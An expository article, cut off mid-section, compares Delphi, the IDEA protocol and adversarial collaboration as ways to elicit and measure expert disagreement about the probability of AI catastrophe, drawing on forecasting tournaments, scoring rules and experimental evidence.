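# Which structured elicitation protocols move entrenched disagreement about AI risk

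## The disagreement and the three protocols

People who have studied the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Some put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something close to it, at one in ten or higher, while others put it below one in a thousand. Ordinary debate has not narrowed the gap. Researchers who faced deadlocks in other fields have developed structured elicitation protocols, which are fixed procedures for collecting several people's judgements and recording or combining them. Three of these have a long enough history to learn from: Delphi, IDEA and adversarial collaboration.

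The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 measured the gap directly. The Forecasting Research Institute described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* how it had brought together domain experts and superforecasters. The domain experts had professional knowledge of the subject and typically worked on these risks in academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median domain expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The domain experts were more pessimistic about other threats too, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found the difference especially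 marked for AI over the long run.

Those medians differ by a factor of about eight, but individual estimates differ much more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures of about 10–25% from interviews with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and associates the AI researcher Yann LeCun with a scenario whose probability is below 0.01%. The low figure is a rough guess based on LeCun's public position, but even with a generous allowance for error, the estimates differ by a factor of several hundred.

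The same paper cites a 2025 study by Field, who traced part of the experts' disagreement to differences in their exposure to the main ideas in AI safety and also identified two polarised camps. Exchanging reasons ought to help if people disagree because they have heard different arguments, but it may only lead each side to restate its view if they start from different pictures of how the world works.

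### Why the question goes to expert judgement

Forecasters normally start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, but AI catastrophe has no past cases to count. Laboratory experiments can test how a present-day system behaves, but what that behaviour implies for the fate of humanity by 2100 remains a matter of argument. Feedback is also slow. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained and adjusts, whereas a person who gives a probability for 2100 will probably never learn how good it was. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies", meaning that forecasters also lack nearer events that reliably stand in for the distant one.

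These are extreme versions of a common difficulty. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues wrote *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* for conservation scientists who must decide how to protect a species or manage a reef when data are missing and delay is harmful. They advise treating expert judgement as a kind of data and collecting it with the same care, using a written procedure that others can check and repeat. The usual, informal alternative is to telephone a few well-known people, or to gather them in a room and write down what the group seems to think.

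It is less certain how far this advice applies. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, divided the material that reaches a decision-maker into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation, which has little or none, and a broad middle area, opinion. He meant his procedure for opinion. He was much more guarded about speculation, and thought it hard to say how a decision-maker could use a refined version of it. Whether a probability of AI catastrophe counts as opinion or speculation is nearly part of the dispute itself. Someone who thinks it is pure speculation has little reason to care how carefully a panel arrived at its number.

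### Delphi

In a Delphi exercise, panellists answer questions anonymously over two or more rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the panel's answers and reasons. The method comes from the RAND Corporation, where Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added the repeated rounds in 1953, building on earlier RAND research into how best to average expert opinions.

According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Like the question about AI, this one had no precedent and could not be tested by experiment. Ten years later, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published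 an account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which Khodyakov (2023) identifies as the first journal article on the method. They described the method's purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical sequence. In the first round, which has no fixed questions, panellists write down what they consider important about the topic, and a facilitator merges their lists into a single questionnaire. In the second round everyone gives numerical answers, and the facilitator sends the panel the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the answers). From the third round on, panellists can revise their answers, and those whose answers lie outside the middle half may have to explain, still anonymously, why they still disagree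 with the majority. The facilitator stops when the answers settle and takes the mean or median of the last round as the panel's judgement, weighting every member equally. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires, in which people outside the interquartile range either defended their answers or reconsidered them.

In the classical design, panellists give a rationale, or written reasons, for their estimates, but many researchers leave this out. Rowe and Wright note that laboratory studies usually start with a ready-made questionnaire, go through only one or two repetitions, and ask for a single figure, such as the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Panellists then see the others' estimates but not their reasons. Rowe and Wright recommend that the facilitator share everyone's rationale along with the average,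 since two people can reach similar numbers for different reasons. They also recommend recruiting between five and twenty experts whose knowledge covers different sides of the problem.

The name "Delphi" covers procedures that differ considerably. Rowe and Wright prefer to read the variations between studies as helping to show which parts make the method effective. They also consider a harsher reading, that the studies have mostly examined different techniques and so reveal little about Delphi itself. For a dispute like the one about AI, the milder reading is more useful because it directs attention to the parts of each procedure, and a panel that exchanges only medians differs from one that exchanges arguments.

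Dalkey explained the purpose of each part. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals because nobody knows whose opinion they are reading. Controlled feedback between rounds reduces what he called noise, talk that serves personal or group interests and has little to do with the problem. Using an average as the group's answer reduces pressure to conform because the panel can report a result without agreeing.

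Delphi's steps do not require consensus, but organisers often run it to reach consensus, and the 1963 paper gives them some support. Hanea and Hemming, in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, list the search for consensus among Delphi's standard elements. Yet Dalkey expected that a significant spread of opinion might remain at the end, and Rowe and Wright say that when panellists have fundamental grounds for their different forecasts, holding more rounds in the hope of forcing agreement would be a mistake. Panellists may well notice when an organiser is aiming for consensus.

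### IDEA

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Hemming and colleagues trace the protocol to requests from the Australian Government for help with biosecurity decisions. Burgman, Hanea, McBride, Hemming and others, many of them at the University of Melbourne, tested individual steps over about ten years in public health, ecology and conservation. They refined the whole sequence in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011.

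"Biosecurity" has two meanings. In Australian government and most of the conservation literature, it means keeping out invasive pests and the diseases of crops, livestock and wildlife. In writing about global catastrophe, it means protection against epidemics, including those that begin with a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses forecasts of biological catastrophe in this second sense, taken from the same 2022 tournament that produced the figures on AI. Pests cross borders often, so forecasters have many past cases to draw on, and inspectors can later check whether a species arrived. An epidemic that threatens civilisation is far more like AI catastrophe, because people must judge both largely without precedents. A good result with pests is therefore weaker evidence about AI than the shared word might suggest.

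An IDEA exercise runs as follows, in the version that Hemming and colleagues describe:

1. A coordinator recruits the panel, ideally ten to twenty people, and has at least two subject specialists, preferably from outside it, check the draft questions for ambiguity. An opening meeting explains the procedure.
2. Each expert investigates the questions alone and sends in a private estimate. Experts may consult anyone they like except the other panellists. They give a lowest and a highest plausible value before their best guess and, for quantities, say how confident they are in that range (the "four-step" format).
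3. An analyst draws a graph for each question that shows every expert's estimate under a codename, together with the group average.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion. He or she picks out contrasting answers and asks what could happen to make the true value so high or so low.
5. Each expert makes a second estimate, again privately and anonymously.
6. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, usually by a simple average, and reports the individual answers next to the combined one.

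Hanea and Hemming explain the purpose of this order. The private first estimate prevents people from anchoring on each other's numbers. Discussion counters availability bias, the habit of judging an event by the examples that come most easily to mind, because other people bring other examples. The private second estimate lets panellists disagree with a forceful or senior colleague after hearing them out, without having to say so aloud. Hemming and colleagues also advise the coordinator to withhold background material until after the first round, since experts may anchor on figures in a briefing document as readily as on a colleague's.

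*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* introduces IDEA as a relatively recent evolution of Delphi. The main change is that panellists talk to each other. The other is the aim of the process, as Hemming and colleagues state that the discussion is meant to settle what the words in the question mean, share evidence and test reasoning, not to produce consensus. It is proper for experts to move closer together after finding that they had been answering different questions, or to keep their positions after finding that the question was the same.

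Hemming and colleagues consider age, publications and reputation poor guides to who will judge well, so they mainly require that panel members can understand the questions. They also want as much variety as possible in background, training and experience. By this standard, a superforecaster with no career in AI could sit on a panel about AI with someone who has worked on it for twenty years.

Practitioners have since used the protocol well beyond conservation. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, adapt it for clinical trials of treatments for rare diseases, where there are too few patients for a conventional study. For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, 33 participants from eight countries used the protocol to gather and score topics where AI, national security and the enhancement of human performance overlap. They scored anonymously in both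 rounds and did not seek consensus. But their scores were judgements about which topics deserve attention, so nobody can later check them against what happened, as they could with probabilities.

### Adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people with opposing views agree on tests or questions that would provide evidence for one view over the other. Psychologists developed it to replace the cycle of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which each side runs its own studies and neither accepts the other's.

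In an early case, Miriam Erez and Gary Latham disagreed about whether people perform better at work when they help set their goals. Erez had evidence that they do, because taking part leads them to accept the goal, while Latham had evidence that participation made no substantial difference. According to SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, they brought in Edwin Locke as mediator and systematically reviewed each other's studies. They then designed four experiments together and published them in 1988.

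Daniel Kahneman named adversarial collaboration and did most to promote it. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture he gave late in life, he dated his first attempt to about forty years earlier, when he and his wife, Anne Treisman, disagreed and ran experiments on apparent motion together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) give the fullest instructions in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. They presented the approach as new, then apologised in an *Erratum* (2001) to Latham, Erez and Locke, who had used it thirteen years earlier.

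Their procedure starts when a scholar who is tempted to write an attack on someone's work proposes joint research instead. If the dispute runs deep, the two sides ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter. Together they design a first study. Before collecting data, each side tries to identify results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret unexpected results. The arbiter records these predictions so that nobody misremembers them later. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one further experiment. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with only one party if the other refuses to cooperate. In the joint article, the parties state what they agree on. Where they still differ, each writes a separate discussion of a length fixed beforehand. They work to deadlines because Mellers and colleagues warn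 that delays lead to conflict.

Their own dispute gives an idea of what a decisive test looks like. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had shown that many people, after reading a description of a politically active woman named Linda, judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In later studies, people estimated how many women like Linda would fit each description. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some of the errors in this version came from the word "and", which can join two groups instead of picking out their overlap. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, for example, isn't inviting only the colleagues who are also friends. He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought would remove the ambiguity. Kahneman accepted this wording as fair but predicted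 that people would still make the error. The two had now agreed on a test and predicted different results. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

The collaborators look for a test that will decide between their views, but they do not have to end in agreement. Mellers and colleagues would judge a project by whether it produces surprising results, useful discussion and new hypotheses to test. Few scholars have tried adversarial collaboration. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, list seventeen projects since 1988, on subjects as varied as loss aversion, parapsychology and consciousness, but caution that the list probably misses unpublished attempts.

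People who disagree about AI catastrophe cannot copy the procedure directly because they have no experiment to design. They can still require each side to say in advance what would change its mind. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the disputed probability. If the two sides can find cruxes that events will settle within a few years, those questions can partly take the place of the experiments used in psychology.

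### The parts side by side

The table sets out each protocol in its standard form. Practice varies, most of all for Delphi.

| Part | Delphi | IDEA | Adversarial collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private first estimate | Yes | Yes, before any contact between panellists about the questions | Not required; each side records its predictions with the arbiter |
| Anonymity | Throughout | For estimates, in both rounds; panellists talk openly in between | None; the parties publish under their own names |
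| Number of rounds | Two or more, often three, until answers settle | Two | A first study, then up to one more proposed by each side |
| Exchange of reasons | In writing, through the facilitator; sometimes averages only | Facilitated discussion, in person or remote | Direct negotiation over the tests, then separate written discussions |
| Choice of panel | Five to twenty experts with varied knowledge | Ten to twenty people, as diverse as possible | The opponents themselves, usually with an arbiter |
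| Aggregation | Mean or median of the last round, equal weights | Mathematical average of the second estimates, usually with equal weights | None; agreed conclusions plus remaining differences |
| Joint design of tests | No, though panellists may help to frame the questions | No, though panellists may clarify the questions | Yes, as the central step |

Anonymity lets a Delphi panellist change an answer without losing face, but it also lets them ignore an argument unnoticed, because no particular person is waiting for a reply. Latham could not ignore Erez's objections in this way. IDEA falls between the two, since panellists have to face questions in the discussion but then estimate privately.

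The choice of panel may matter more for AI than it did in the fields where Delphi and IDEA were developed. Both protocols call for varied panels, because the mistakes of different people partly cancel out. But a coordinator could follow this guidance, choosing people who differ in age, country and training, and still assemble a panel on which nearly everyone thinks catastrophe unlikely. Agreement on such a panel would not resolve the wider dispute. An adversarial collaboration avoids this problem because it begins only once two opponents have signed up. The organisers of the 2022 tournament took a similar precaution with a much larger group, recruiting 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts.

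## How to tell whether a protocol has worked

A protocol can succeed by making people's estimates more accurate, bringing those estimates closer together, or helping people understand each other better. Each of these can happen without the others, but organisers are tempted to treat convergence as a sign of the other two because it is the easiest to measure.

### Accuracy, convergence and understanding

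*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) showed that a group can converge without becoming more accurate. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and were paid for answers close to the truth. Between answers, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers, depending on the question. When they saw the average or the individual answers, their estimates converged sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true value ended up further from the middle of the group's answers, and the students became more confident.

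These students had no reason to conform, since they earned money only for accuracy. Members of a real panel may also dislike standing alone. Critics have long suspected Delphi of encouraging this kind of conformity, and *Delphi Critique* described its results as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The danger is greatest when most of a panel starts out wrong in the same direction. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, answers then cluster more tightly around the wrong value, which looks like agreement.

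The result also depends on whether an organiser measures the accuracy of the group's average or of its individual members. Lorenz and colleagues rely on the identity that the squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people answer 12 and 20. Their average is 16, with a squared error of 36. Their individual squared errors are 4 and 100, which average 52, and the variance is 16. If both people now switch to 16, the average individual error falls from 52 to 36, but the group's error stays at 36, and the error of the person who said 12 rises from 4 to 36.

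Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) reported a more encouraging result in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. Students at the University of Pennsylvania made two private estimates for each of 16 questions, and some of them discussed the question between estimates in a 90-second online chat among eight to ten people. The second estimates of those who had the discussion were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, and the spread fell on at least 13. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve on any question.

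Gürçay and colleagues suggest that reasons may have helped where bare numbers had not. That is plausible, but these comparisons concern the errors of individuals, which can fall just because people move towards a sensible average. Their own model of how people revise does not mention arguments at all:

new estimate = (c/n) × own first estimate + (1 − c/n) × group median

n is the size of the group and c is the number of members the person expects to do worse than they will. In a group of ten, someone who expects seven others to do worse moves 30% of the way to the median. On this model, people who have a low opinion of their opponents' judgement hardly move, which is roughly what one would expect in an entrenched dispute.

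The two experiments need not contradict each other. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of social influence depended on the combination of how the initial estimates were distributed and how much a few members dominated the network.

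Forecasters can become more accurate without converging. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 40% and 70%, then move to 60% and 90% after reading a new report. If the event happens, both forecasts have improved, but they are still 30 points apart.

People can also understand each other and still disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 adversarial collaboration in which concerned and sceptical participants could summarise each other's arguments well but barely changed their forecasts. Equally, people can give the same estimate for different reasons. An organiser can test understanding by asking each person to state the opponent's case and letting the opponent judge the summary.

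### Scoring measures

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score barely separates forecasts of rare events, such as catastrophes, when the event does not happen. A forecast of 1% then scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the first forecast is ten times the second, and it would take a very large number of questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

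Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. About a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20% will happen. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) assess the calibration of ranges by counting how often an expert's interval contains the true value. Intervals given with 80% confidence should contain it eight times in ten. An expert could achieve this with uselessly wide intervals, so Hemming and colleagues also measure informativeness, which is higher when intervals are narrower. Improving informativeness can worsen calibration, because a narrower interval is more likely to miss the true value.

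Many organisers report the interquartile range as a measure of convergence, but it can hide a minority that strongly disagrees. If eight members of a panel say about 0.1% and two say 25%, the middle half of the answers has almost no spread, however far the two are from the rest. In a dispute between camps, the distance between the camps' estimates is a more informative measure.

### One gap on two scales

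That distance depends on the scale. At the start of the 2023 collaboration, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. Two months later the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

One can measure the difference between two probabilities in percentage points or in log odds. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 9%.

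| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% (log odds −1.10) | 20% (log odds −1.39) | |
| Sceptical median | 0.10% (log odds −6.91) | 0.12% (log odds −6.72) | |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.90 | 19.88 | 20% smaller |
| Gap in log odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% smaller |

Each side's share of the change also depends on the scale. The concerned side accounts for nearly all the change in percentage points, but the sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% accounts for almost two-fifths of the change in log odds.

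Percentage points are the right scale for decisions that weigh a loss by its probability. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should care far more about a fall in estimated risk from 25% to 20% (5 points) than about a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% (0.02 points).

Log odds are better for studying what divides people because, under Bayes' rule, a finding adds the same amount to two people's log odds if they agree on how strongly it points to catastrophe. Suppose both camps accept that some finding is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming. The concerned camp's median would rise from 25% to about 77%, and the sceptical camp's from 0.10% to about 1%. The gap would triple in percentage points, even though both camps had interpreted the evidence identically. An equally strong reassuring finding would instead lower the medians to about 3% and 0.01%, and the gap would shrink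 to about 3 percentage points. Someone who measured only percentage points could mistake that effect of good news for persuasion.

Log odds have the opposite fault, because they magnify differences between tiny probabilities. The lowest sceptical forecast in the collaboration rose from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%. In log odds, that rise is larger than the gap between the two medians, but it is hard to think of a decision it would change.

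The choice of average also matters. The concerned group's mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, and the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The gap between these means shrank by 16% when measured in percentage points, but by only about 2% in log odds. Organisers should choose the scale and the average before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards would let them report almost any amount of convergence up to a fifth.

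### Standing in for an outcome in 2100

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, and even knowing the outcome would do little to settle whose forecast was right. If no catastrophe happens, the forecaster who said 0.1% will get a better Brier score than the one who said 25%, but both thought a catastrophe probably wouldn't happen. Researchers therefore use substitutes for forecast accuracy to judge whether a protocol has worked.

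One way is to score the same people on near-term questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence about this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. They also point out that domain experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about near-term AI while disagreeing about extinction, and a question can't favour either side when both predict the same thing. The domain experts did expect an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2035. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported that two companies had announced perfect scores for their systems that year. Both groups' dates were too late, and the superforecasters were further off. This counts in the experts' favour on the pace of progress, but it is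 only indirect evidence about whether advanced AI would kill everyone.

Another substitute is the calibration question, whose answer the organiser already knows or soon will. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say such questions should match the real one in subject and format and require the same kind of thinking. They see no reason to assume that someone who does well on one kind of task will do well on another. By that standard, no available question closely resembles the question of whether humans will go extinct by 2100.

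Organisers can also ask people to predict other people's forecasts, and can check these predictions as soon as the forecasts are in. This is a fair test of understanding but a much weaker test of accuracy, since someone can perfectly predict the forecasts of a panel that is mistaken. The results are also easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the discussion of it, a reader objected that the institute had reported predicted shares of the panel as if they were probabilities, and the institute changed its wording. The two are different, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

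### What a sound trial needs

A trial needs a control group whose members revise their estimates without the treatment. The 2023 collaboration had none, and it took place just after the release of GPT-4, while regulators and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the policy response, which they could have learned about without taking part. The organisers had also recruited people for their extreme views. People who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between, so some convergence was likely anyway. A control group recruited in the same way would show how much convergence happens without the treatment.

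Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for a long discussion may already be more willing to change their minds. The trial also needs questions whose answers will later be known. Hemming and colleagues met both conditions in a study of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked about 14 future quantities, such as starfish density and water temperature, that monitoring programmes later measured. But all eight groups held a discussion, so a better second estimate might have come from the discussion or just from thinking about the question again. Gürçay and colleagues could separate these effects because some of their students answered twice on their own, though their questions were closer to trivia.

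A private first estimate, as in IDEA, gives the trial its baseline. It may also affect whether feedback helps. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* argues that seeing other people's votes improves a group's decision only if members have first voted independently, and otherwise harms it.

Few experiments start with people who already hold opposing views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. It compared a debate between AI advisers with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time, and it measured accuracy, change of belief and calibration separately. A trial on AI risk could copy this design with near-term questions.

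Trials of whole protocols are even rarer. Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to compare IDEA properly with its main alternatives, so most of the useful evidence is about individual parts of protocols.

### Whether to ask for a single probability

All these measures assume that a probability expresses what a person thinks. Lohn (2026) disputes this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance and much less from chance, and that a single number mixes the two.

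Lohn uses the example of a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the "Belief" in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star, meaning how much the evidence against it leaves open, is 4/6. The interval between the two represents ignorance.

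For AI, Lohn proposes that each expert divide a total of 1 among certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the ordinary probability is C/(C + N). A sceptic with [C, N, I] = [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned person with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has a probability of 25%. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet they give the case for catastrophe the same weight. They disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows, so more arguments for catastrophe would not address their disagreement. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the real camps probably differ in Belief as well.

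People who prefer single probabilities can reasonably reply that a probability can be a degree of belief, as *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* notes, so an expert can state one without knowing any frequencies. Single numbers also let readers compare experts and let organisers score them on questions that resolve. An expert who answers with an interval from 0 to 1 can never be wrong. Hanea and colleagues add that bounds on the probability of a one-off event have no clear operational meaning. They would still ask for bounds to make experts consider reasons on both sides, but would use only the best estimate in later calculations.

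Lohn concedes that nobody knows whether Belief and Plausibility would be more accurate than probabilities, and that the methods for combining them can give strange results. For example, if two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32% when the analyst counts the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the combination rule, when the analyst counts them as certainty that there will be no catastrophe.

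The case for single probabilities is strong for near-term questions, where forecasts can be scored. It is weaker for 2100, because nobody can score those forecasts and asking two more questions about the strength of the evidence on each side takes little effort. The answers might also reveal a change that the probability doesn't show. A participant could move from [0.25, 0.75, 0] to [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], going from a firm view of the odds to almost complete ignorance, and report 25% both times.

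## Anonymous answers over repeated rounds

In an ordinary meeting, people hear an argument together with the speaker's rank, reputation and manner. A junior researcher may hesitate to contradict the head of a laboratory, and someone who has defended a figure for an hour may be embarrassed to give it up. Delphi's designers hid panellists' names to remove both pressures, and added feedback between rounds so they could still learn from one another.

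These two devices can work against each other. Anonymity hides who holds an opinion, but a summary of the answers shows which opinion most of the panel holds. Rowe and Wright distinguish informational influence, where people change their answers because they have learned something, from normative influence, where they change them to fit in with the group. They suspect that a facilitator who reports only an average may encourage normative influence, which Delphi's designers wanted to remove.

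They still think Delphi may suit disputes in which disagreement is likely to be severe or politically awkward, because a refereed, anonymous process should limit personality clashes and power games. The dispute about AI catastrophe fits that description. But this advice is their opinion, and none of the experiments they describe varied anonymity alone. A Delphi panel differs from an ordinary meeting in its anonymity, rounds, feedback and use of an average, so any of these could explain a difference in accuracy between the two.

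### Who moves and who holds

Repeated rounds could make a group more accurate even if nobody learns anything new about the question. Parenté and Anderson-Parenté proposed in 1987 that better-informed panellists ("hold-outs") keep their answers while less-informed panellists ("swingers") move towards the group average.

Suppose the true value is 100. Two well-informed panellists both say 100, and three others say 150, 200 and 250. The mean is 160 and the median is 150. The facilitator reports the median, and the panellists who said 200 and 250 move halfway towards it while the rest keep their answers. The answers are now 100, 100, 150, 175 and 200. Their mean is 145, which is closer to the true value because the panellists who knew least moved most.

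The same process can make the group's answer less accurate. If the two well-informed panellists move halfway to the median and the other three keep theirs, the answers become 125, 125, 150, 200 and 250, and the mean rises to 170. This happens because most of the panel was wrong in the same direction, and the two who were right moved toward the majority.

In both cases the median stays at 150. Panellists who move towards the median without crossing it cannot change it, and the median alone gives nobody a reason to cross it. An organiser who takes the last round's median as the group's answer therefore gains nothing from this mechanism.

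Rowe and Wright found some support for the theory in an experiment published in 1996. The panellists who were more accurate in the first round changed their answers less in later rounds, and the group's average moved towards their answers. A rival theory holds that the least confident people move most, regardless of how much they know. If so, rounds help only when the more confident panellists also know more. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer found in 1975 that more confident panellists changed less, but Rowe and Wright found no such link.

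Other experiments suggest that repeated rounds help only if some panellists know the subject. Jolson and Rossow asked staff of a computing company and naval personnel to estimate factual quantities. Each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on other questions. Riggs asked students to forecast the points margin in college football games, and Delphi improved their forecasts more for a game they knew more about. If nobody on a panel knows the diameter of Jupiter, for example, each member has good reason to move towards the panel's average, but that average is made up of guesses as poor as their own.

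In a 1984 experiment by Parenté and colleagues, Delphi panels became more accurate over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would happen. If the result carries over to AI, Delphi should improve forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability more than estimates of the probability that it destroys humanity.

The theory also assumes that the people who keep their answers between rounds know more than those who change them. In the dispute about AI, committed members of both camps are likely to keep their answers, and undecided members are the most likely to change theirs. The undecided will move towards the median, which lies with whichever camp the organiser recruited in greater numbers. A panel with eight sceptics and two concerned members would lower their estimates of the risk, and a panel with the opposite balance would raise them. Neither change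 would be evidence of which camp was right.

### The record against other methods

In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright counted the experiments that compared Delphi's accuracy with that of other methods. The first two rows of the table give their totals, and the last two give the number of studies they describe.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
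| Simple average of first or independent answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary meetings | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Private estimates before and after a live discussion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Other structured methods | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only five of the twelve studies that favored Delphi reported a significant gain in accuracy, and two of those five may have used the same data. In five others, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that was not statistically significant. The remaining two, the experiments on experts' own fields and on the timing of events, found an advantage only under certain conditions. By contrast, Gustafson and colleagues found that their Delphi groups' final answers were less accurate than their first ones on seven of eight items, and Boje and Murnighan found a decline on three of four.

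The comparison with ordinary meetings leaves out a ninth study, by Brockhoff, because its result was mixed. Brockhoff found Delphi more accurate on almanac-style factual questions but less accurate on forecasts. Rowe and Wright point out that the forecasts may have been harder, but the result still gives some reason for doubt about using Delphi for forecasting.

Delphi also showed no consistent advantage over other structured methods, such as asking groups to argue both for and against their judgements or letting a group choose its best member to answer for it. It clearly outperformed groups given rules for handling conflict, but did clearly worse than groups whose leaders had been taught to run a problem-solving discussion, although the study behind that second result used a measure that combined the quality of a decision with how readily people accepted it. Delphi's gain over ordinary meetings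 may therefore come more from having some structure than from its particular structure.

A count of wins also doesn't measure their size. Rowe and Wright acknowledge that the differences are not always large and that the time and cost of a Delphi may outweigh them.

Some of the gain between a panel's first and last answers may also come from panellists reconsidering their answers, not from feedback. Boje and Murnighan, and Parenté and colleagues, included groups who answered repeatedly without feedback, and these groups did as well as the Delphi groups or better. However, panellists who know that others will read their answers may take more care in the first round, which would make the first-round average harder to improve on.

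Rowe and Wright's main caveat is that most of these experiments tested a simplified laboratory version of Delphi, usually with students answering questions from almanacs. They consider this version a weak representative of the method. The meetings it was compared with were simplified too. Members of a real committee know their subject, care about the result and have some idea which colleagues to trust, so a real meeting might do better than a laboratory one.

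Sackman dismissed Delphi's consensus as group suggestion in his 1975 *Delphi Critique*. He also argued that the early researchers had too little training in social science to use sound methods. Other critics complained of ambiguous questionnaires and superficial analysis. Later researchers, many of them social scientists, answered part of this criticism by running proper experiments. The charge of group suggestion is harder to dismiss. When panellists see only an average, suggestion would narrow the spread of their answers, and because some groups did just as well without feedback, there is little sign that panellists learned from it.

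### Feedback of numbers and feedback of reasons

Sackman's criticism applies much less to panels that exchange reasons. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared three kinds of panel. The first answered again with no feedback, the second saw means and medians, and the third saw the other panellists' reasons but no averages. The panels that saw reasons improved most.

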